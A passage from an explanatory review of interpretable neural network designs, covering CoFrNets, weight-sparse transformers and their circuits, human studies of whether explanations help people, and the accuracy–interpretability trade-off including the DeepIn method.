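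An additive variant, CoFrNet-D, gives each ladder a single input, so a person can plot every ladder as a curve. CoFrNet-D can't solve XOR because its score has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). The scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) therefore have the same total as those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the first pair can't both be positive while the second pair are both negative. CoFrNet-DL adds ladders that use all the inputs, which lets it represent interactions but makes it harder to read.

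The table gives Puri and colleagues' accuracies in per cent. The last row is the best black-box model they list.

| Model | Waveform (table) | Credit card (table) | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFrNet-DL | 87 | 71 | 87 | 84 |
| CoFrNet-D | 69 | 66 | 38 | 80 |
| Fully connected network | 34 | 50 | 35 | 83 |
| Best black-box model | 86 | 75 | 99 | 96 |

The fully connected networks make a poor baseline because their results on the two tables are about what guessing would give, so something probably went wrong in training. On CIFAR-10, Grover and colleagues' fully connected network reached 49%. The 87% for CoFrNet-DL is surprisingly high for ladders that work directly on pixels, and so is the 69% that Puri and colleagues report on ImageNet, their largest test. The inventors reported both results themselves, and the rival methods date from 2021 or earlier. I'd want an independent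 replication before relying on either result.

### Removing most of the connections

Bilinear layers, KANs and CoFrNets all change the nonlinearity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept the nonlinearity but forced most of the weights to be zero while training language models on Python code. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a person can follow them one by one.

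After each training step, the method keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights, and the number kept usually falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible for one simple decision. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model acts as a two-class classifier, choosing between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. To isolate the circuit for a task, they attached an on/off switch to every unit and every channel (an internal value that layers read or write), and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts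 on as possible. The parts they switched off stay fixed at their average activation over the training data, rather than at zero.

At any given task loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense (ordinary) model with similar overall performance. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one value that is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

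A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, a long nested list should look like a flat one. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists and the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

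This is some of the best evidence for any of these designs, because a person who understood the circuit predicted which inputs would land on the wrong side of the boundary. But the three circuits the researchers studied by hand were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be difficult to find without knowing the task in advance.

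### Are the circuits what the model uses?

When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task collapsed, so the circuit is necessary. It is also sufficient, because it can do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. This doesn't prove that the circuit works the same way inside the full model. The switches are trained to make the task succeed, so they may select parts that can do it once the others are frozen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which the unused parts take varied values from real text.

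Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. The small circuits are therefore reproducible, but a small circuit that performs a task doesn't necessarily explain how the model performs it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

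By their strictest measure, 15% of the non-zero weights passed in one sparse model and 9.6% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. So sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description that passes. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

### Size and cost

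If a model's total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because it has more possible places to put those weights. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes this as a challenge.

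Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Leo Gao calls this extra computation a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the level of the most capable models.

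*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses less extreme sparsity at a larger scale. It trains transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal proofs, with 25% to 90% of the weights at zero. At 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain.

Deleting the smallest or least useful weights from a finished dense model would take less compute than training a sparse one from the start, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this doesn't simplify the computation. In a vision transformer that sorts photographs into classes, the circuits for individual classes were slightly larger after pruning at the same fidelity, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of the network's nodes. A network with fewer weights therefore need not have a simpler boundary. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with sparsity from the start, because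 the pruned networks had far more non-zero weights than OpenAI's sparsest models.

Another way is to train the dense model further with a sparsity constraint, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does for attention. In GPT-2, an older language model, only about 40–50% of the most important attention heads on two tasks were the same before and after this training. The paper describes this change as intended, since the method aims to reorganise the computation. But we therefore can't learn how the original model reached its decisions by reading the sparse one.

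Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model.

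Limiting how many units are active may also be enough, without removing any connections. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the next word on 14 of 16 prompts. Removing those neurons typically cut the probability to about 12% of its original value. On some prompts, though, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons could produce the same word. For those prompts, even a perfect understanding of the small circuit might not be enough to predict what the model would do without it.

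## Whether people understand these models better, and what accuracy they cost

The researchers who studied the bracket circuit in a sparse transformer could predict some of the model's mistakes, but they had trained the model themselves. To find out whether an explanation helps anyone else, experimenters have to give it to people who don't know the model and set them a task with a right answer.

Experiments commonly ask participants to predict the model's output on a new input, decide whether a prediction is wrong, or identify a hidden bias, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of a photograph. A good experiment needs a group that does the same task without the explanation.

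### Why a convincing explanation proves little

Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing is an easier but unreliable test, because they tend to say yes even when the prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that makes heatmaps for ordinary networks. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows its own computation. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

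The table gives results in per cent for photographs of 200 bird species, with the species names hidden. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

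| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

If an explanation helped people find mistakes, they would believe far fewer of the wrong predictions than of the correct ones. The gap was about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and only 3 for ProtoTree. GradCAM did best when participants could compare four explanations, but only on photographs the network classified correctly. On those it got wrong, participants picked the correct species 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

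People can fail to read an explanation even when it is part of the model's own computation, as happened with BagNet. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest total, so participants could identify its prediction just by picking the most strongly coloured of four heatmaps. They did so about 50% of the time when the prediction was correct and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the most likely classes look too similar. The problem is probably worst near the decision boundary, where the totals for two classes are almost equal.

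The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants only had to make the last two decisions on a path. They still did little better than guessing. They could follow a simple example tree, answering 86.5% of the questions about it correctly, but had trouble deciding whether a prototype was present in the photograph. Their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores, which supports the objection that an encoder can measure similarity differently from how people judge it.

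*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separates the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so participants can't follow the network's procedure. It also argues that finely graded ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. The first objection is fair for ProtoPNet, whose class score is a weighted sum of similarities. But if participants had seen the similarities and weights, they could have calculated the scores and named the predicted class without understanding the matches.

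People's ratings of their own understanding are no better as evidence. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding 3.8 on average after the task, where 3 means fair and 4 means good, and 3.5 after seeing how they had done.

### A clear formula can help or distract

A short linear formula is simpler than a heatmap or a prototype, so people might understand it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. For all but one apartment, every version made the same prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

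Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which people can work out in their heads. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula, although it was exact, linear and short enough to fit on a screen. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison with people who saw no formula, but the result appeared in both of the experiments that measured it.

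People who understood the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model without a formula, although following either would have improved their estimates. Seeing the formula made it harder to notice a mistake. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much. In three of the four experiments, participants who saw the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than those who didn't.

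The exception was an experiment in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the final experiment, the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlook what is odd about the apartment because the coefficients overload their attention.

The researchers had used the coefficients to find this weakness and design the unusual apartments, so the formula was useful for finding the model's failures even though it distracted people who were trying to price an apartment. The models in these experiments predicted prices, but a linear classifier computes the same kind of sum and then compares it with a threshold to choose a class.

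### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested predictability for image classifiers. Participants first studied K images along with the classifier's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps. They then had to predict the classifier's output on new images, without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps at this stage matters, because an explanation can give away the answer for one image without teaching anything about the next. The usefulness of an explanation is

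Utility-K = (outputs predicted correctly after training with explanations) / (outputs predicted correctly after training without them)

where both numbers are shares of the test images. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The experiment had 1,150 participants, six heatmap methods and three classification tasks. The table gives the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly in the last of three sessions, and the usefulness over all three, for two of the methods.

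| Task | No heatmaps | GradCAM | SmoothGrad | Usefulness, GradCAM | Usefulness, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 84.1 | 78.0 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet photographs | 58.8 | 54.1 | 61.4 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A heatmap that highlights the background reveals almost the whole rule, and a person can then apply it to any new photograph. In the ImageNet task, the network had misclassified half of the photographs, and none of the six methods scored above 1. The network may well have relied on the same object that the participant was looking at, in which case knowing which part of the image it used wouldn't explain its mistakes.

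Some participants saw heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier. These had a usefulness between 0.94 and 1.02, so the gains on the first two tasks weren't simply due to having a picture to look at. Colin and colleagues also found the standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which methods would help people. Even an explanation that does well on exactness therefore has to pass a separate test of predictability. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still uses this framework.

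### Finding a hidden bias

The most direct test of a design from the earlier sections is *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an invertible network, whose linear boundary in feature space can be decoded into images, to distinguish two invented animals made of blocks. The animals differ in leg position, but the researchers also made colour and block shape vary with the class. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

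Participants had to say whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw rows of decoded images in which the score gradually changed from one class to the other. A second group saw highlighted regions for concepts that an algorithm had found in the network. The third saw only 50 ordinary images, sorted by the network's score. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

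| Explanation | All five | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted images only | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, the decoded images did not help people significantly more than the sorted images, which need no interpretable architecture. They did help people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the sorted images. With the concepts, people scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The concepts highlighted regions of an image, but a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or legs mattered.

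People who saw the decoded images did worse on the background, because its colour changed slightly with the score. Sixt and colleagues count "relevant" as the wrong answer here, although changing the background flipped the network's prediction in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for block shape, which they count as relevant. Unlike block shape, the background pushed images across the boundary in no consistent direction. It was therefore not a bias, but a participant who said that it could affect the class would have been right.

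### Which designs remain untested

According to Kim and colleagues, HIVE was the first human study of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. None of the four studies tested deep linearly gated networks, B-cos networks, bilinear layers, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, CoFrNets or weight-sparse transformers. The evidence for these designs comes mostly from technical measurements and researchers' own interpretations of the models. Those interpretations can show what experts learn from a model, but not what other people would learn.

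The tests of FaCT and concept bottlenecks described earlier did not measure how well people can predict the model's outputs. Colin and colleagues' procedure could measure this for either design, ideally with many test images close to the decision boundary.

### Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. Many of the designs described earlier lose no more accuracy than that. But participants in the same studies believed most of the wrong predictions they saw, so these numbers measure how much people like explanations, not how much explanations help them.

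Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no such trade-off. Zapata Gonzalez draws on her work in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (2026) to argue more narrowly that the trade-off need not exist for tabular data, in contrast to images and language. Dziugaite and colleagues argue in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) that restricting the class of models must sometimes reduce accuracy.

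The two positions are compatible once we separate what a class of models can represent from what training finds. On new data,

error of the trained model = lowest error possible in the class + extra error from training

A trained model usually has more error than the best model in its class because the data is limited and training is imperfect. Removing models from the class can never reduce the lowest possible error, because the best remaining model was already in the class. But it can reduce the extra error, because there are fewer ways to fit noise in the data.

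Suppose the best unrestricted model has an error of 5% and training adds 7 points, for a total of 12%. The best interpretable model has an error of 7%, but training adds only 2 points, so its total is lower, at 9%. With much more data, training might add 2 points to the unrestricted model's error and half a point to the interpretable model's. The unrestricted model would then have the lower total, at 7% against 7.5%.

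On some tasks, models in the restricted class stay inaccurate no matter how much data they are trained on. Any linear classifier gets at least one of the four XOR points wrong, so its error is at least 25% if all four are equally common. On other tasks, the best boundary may already be simple. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature model was almost as accurate as the one with eight features.

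Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for tables with meaningful columns and limited data. Deep linearly gated networks fit this pattern, as they roughly matched random forests on tables but were several points less accurate than ReLU networks on photographs. For photographs, a rule simple enough to read directly in terms of pixels is unlikely to be nearly as accurate as the best rule.

### DeepIn: reducing the input before the network

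A recent method aims to avoid the trade-off by leaving the class of models unrestricted and letting training simplify the network. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, call it DeepIn. It puts a matrix B in front of an ordinary deep network g:

f(x) = g(Bx)

B has one row and one column per input. It can therefore be the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so f can be any function that g can compute alone. Training penalizes the length of each row and column of B and removes those that become short enough. Each remaining row defines a weighted sum of inputs, which Tan and colleagues call a representation. If a column is zero, the corresponding input has no effect on the network's output. Further penalties remove weights and layers from g.

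For example, both hidden units in the ReLU network for XOR depend only on x1 + x2, so B needs just one row, (1, 1). The function g then takes a single number, and we could read both boundary lines from its graph.

The reduction also simplifies the boundary in higher dimensions. If Bv = 0, then B(x + v) = Bx, so moving an input along v never takes it across the boundary. On MNIST, DeepIn kept an average of about 332 rows out of 784, which left about 452 independent directions like v. About 327 of these corresponded to individual pixels that the network ignored. In the other 332 directions, g can bend the boundary as much as any deep network can.

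Tan and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks at a rate of about n^(−2β/(d₀ + 2β)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, d₀ is the number of representations the true function needs, and β measures how smooth that function is. With β = 2, ten times as much data lowers the bound by about 64% when d₀ = 5, but by only about 4% when d₀ = 200. A simpler model should therefore also predict better when the true function depends on only a few combinations of the inputs.

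Simulations with such data support this. When the answer depended on five combinations of 200 inputs, DeepIn found between four and five of them on average. Its prediction error was 0.16, compared with 0.36 for a plain network. The results on real data were more mixed. The table gives accuracy for the two image collections, where higher is better, and prediction error for the other two datasets, where lower is better. The rivals are other networks that select their inputs.

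| Data | Plain network | Best rival | DeepIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 95.8% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Clothing, accuracy | 88.7% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Patients' cognitive scores, error | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| Comments on blog posts, error | 0.424 | 0.462 | 0.363 |

The abstract's claim that DeepIn reduces error "by up to 30%" comes from a comparison with competing methods. Compared with the plain network, the error fell by 14.3% on the blog data and 3.5% on the patient data. The patient data has only 295 samples, and the plain network's error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a difference of 0.015 could easily be due to chance. The blog result is much stronger, because the runs differed little and DeepIn used only 11 representations of about 31 inputs.

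The image results don't show that a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. The plain network's 95.8% accuracy is low even for a fully connected network. The fully connected networks that Grover and colleagues used for comparison reached 98%, which is higher than DeepIn's accuracy.

Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret DeepIn. For the images, they looked at which pixels mattered and found, for example, that the model identified T-shirts by their sleeves and collars. Individual rows of B are also hard to interpret, because mixing the rows and undoing the mixing inside g leaves the output unchanged. The researchers use a mathematical convention to pick one version of B, but people may not be able to make sense of that version.

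### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy, one should train the same architecture with and without it, on the same data and with equal tuning effort. Tan and colleagues used one architecture for all methods on each dataset. But they tuned four penalties for DeepIn on validation data, so the plain network should have had a comparable search over ordinary ways to prevent overfitting. The comparison of deep linearly gated networks with ReLU networks on tabular data had a similar weakness.

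"The same training budget" can mean the same number of examples or the same amount of computation. This choice changed the result for the bilinear language model, and it matters far more for weight-sparse transformers because they need much more computation than dense models.

Someone choosing a classifier also needs to know how much less accurate it is than the best model available. For photographs, the comparison should be with a current convolutional network or transformer with a suitable training schedule, not a fully connected network that receives the pixels as a list. The task must also be hard enough to reveal a difference. Even a linear classifier separates boots from bags almost perfectly, so almost any restriction on the model will seem to leave accuracy unchanged on that task.

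A model's accuracy and the evidence that people understand it should come from the same trained model. The B-cos networks with the most recognisable weights, for example, were not the most accurate. DeepIn's accuracies are for all ten digits or types of clothing, but its clearest pictures come from separate tasks with only two classes, such as T-shirts and sneakers, which take a much simpler boundary to separate than T-shirts and dresses.
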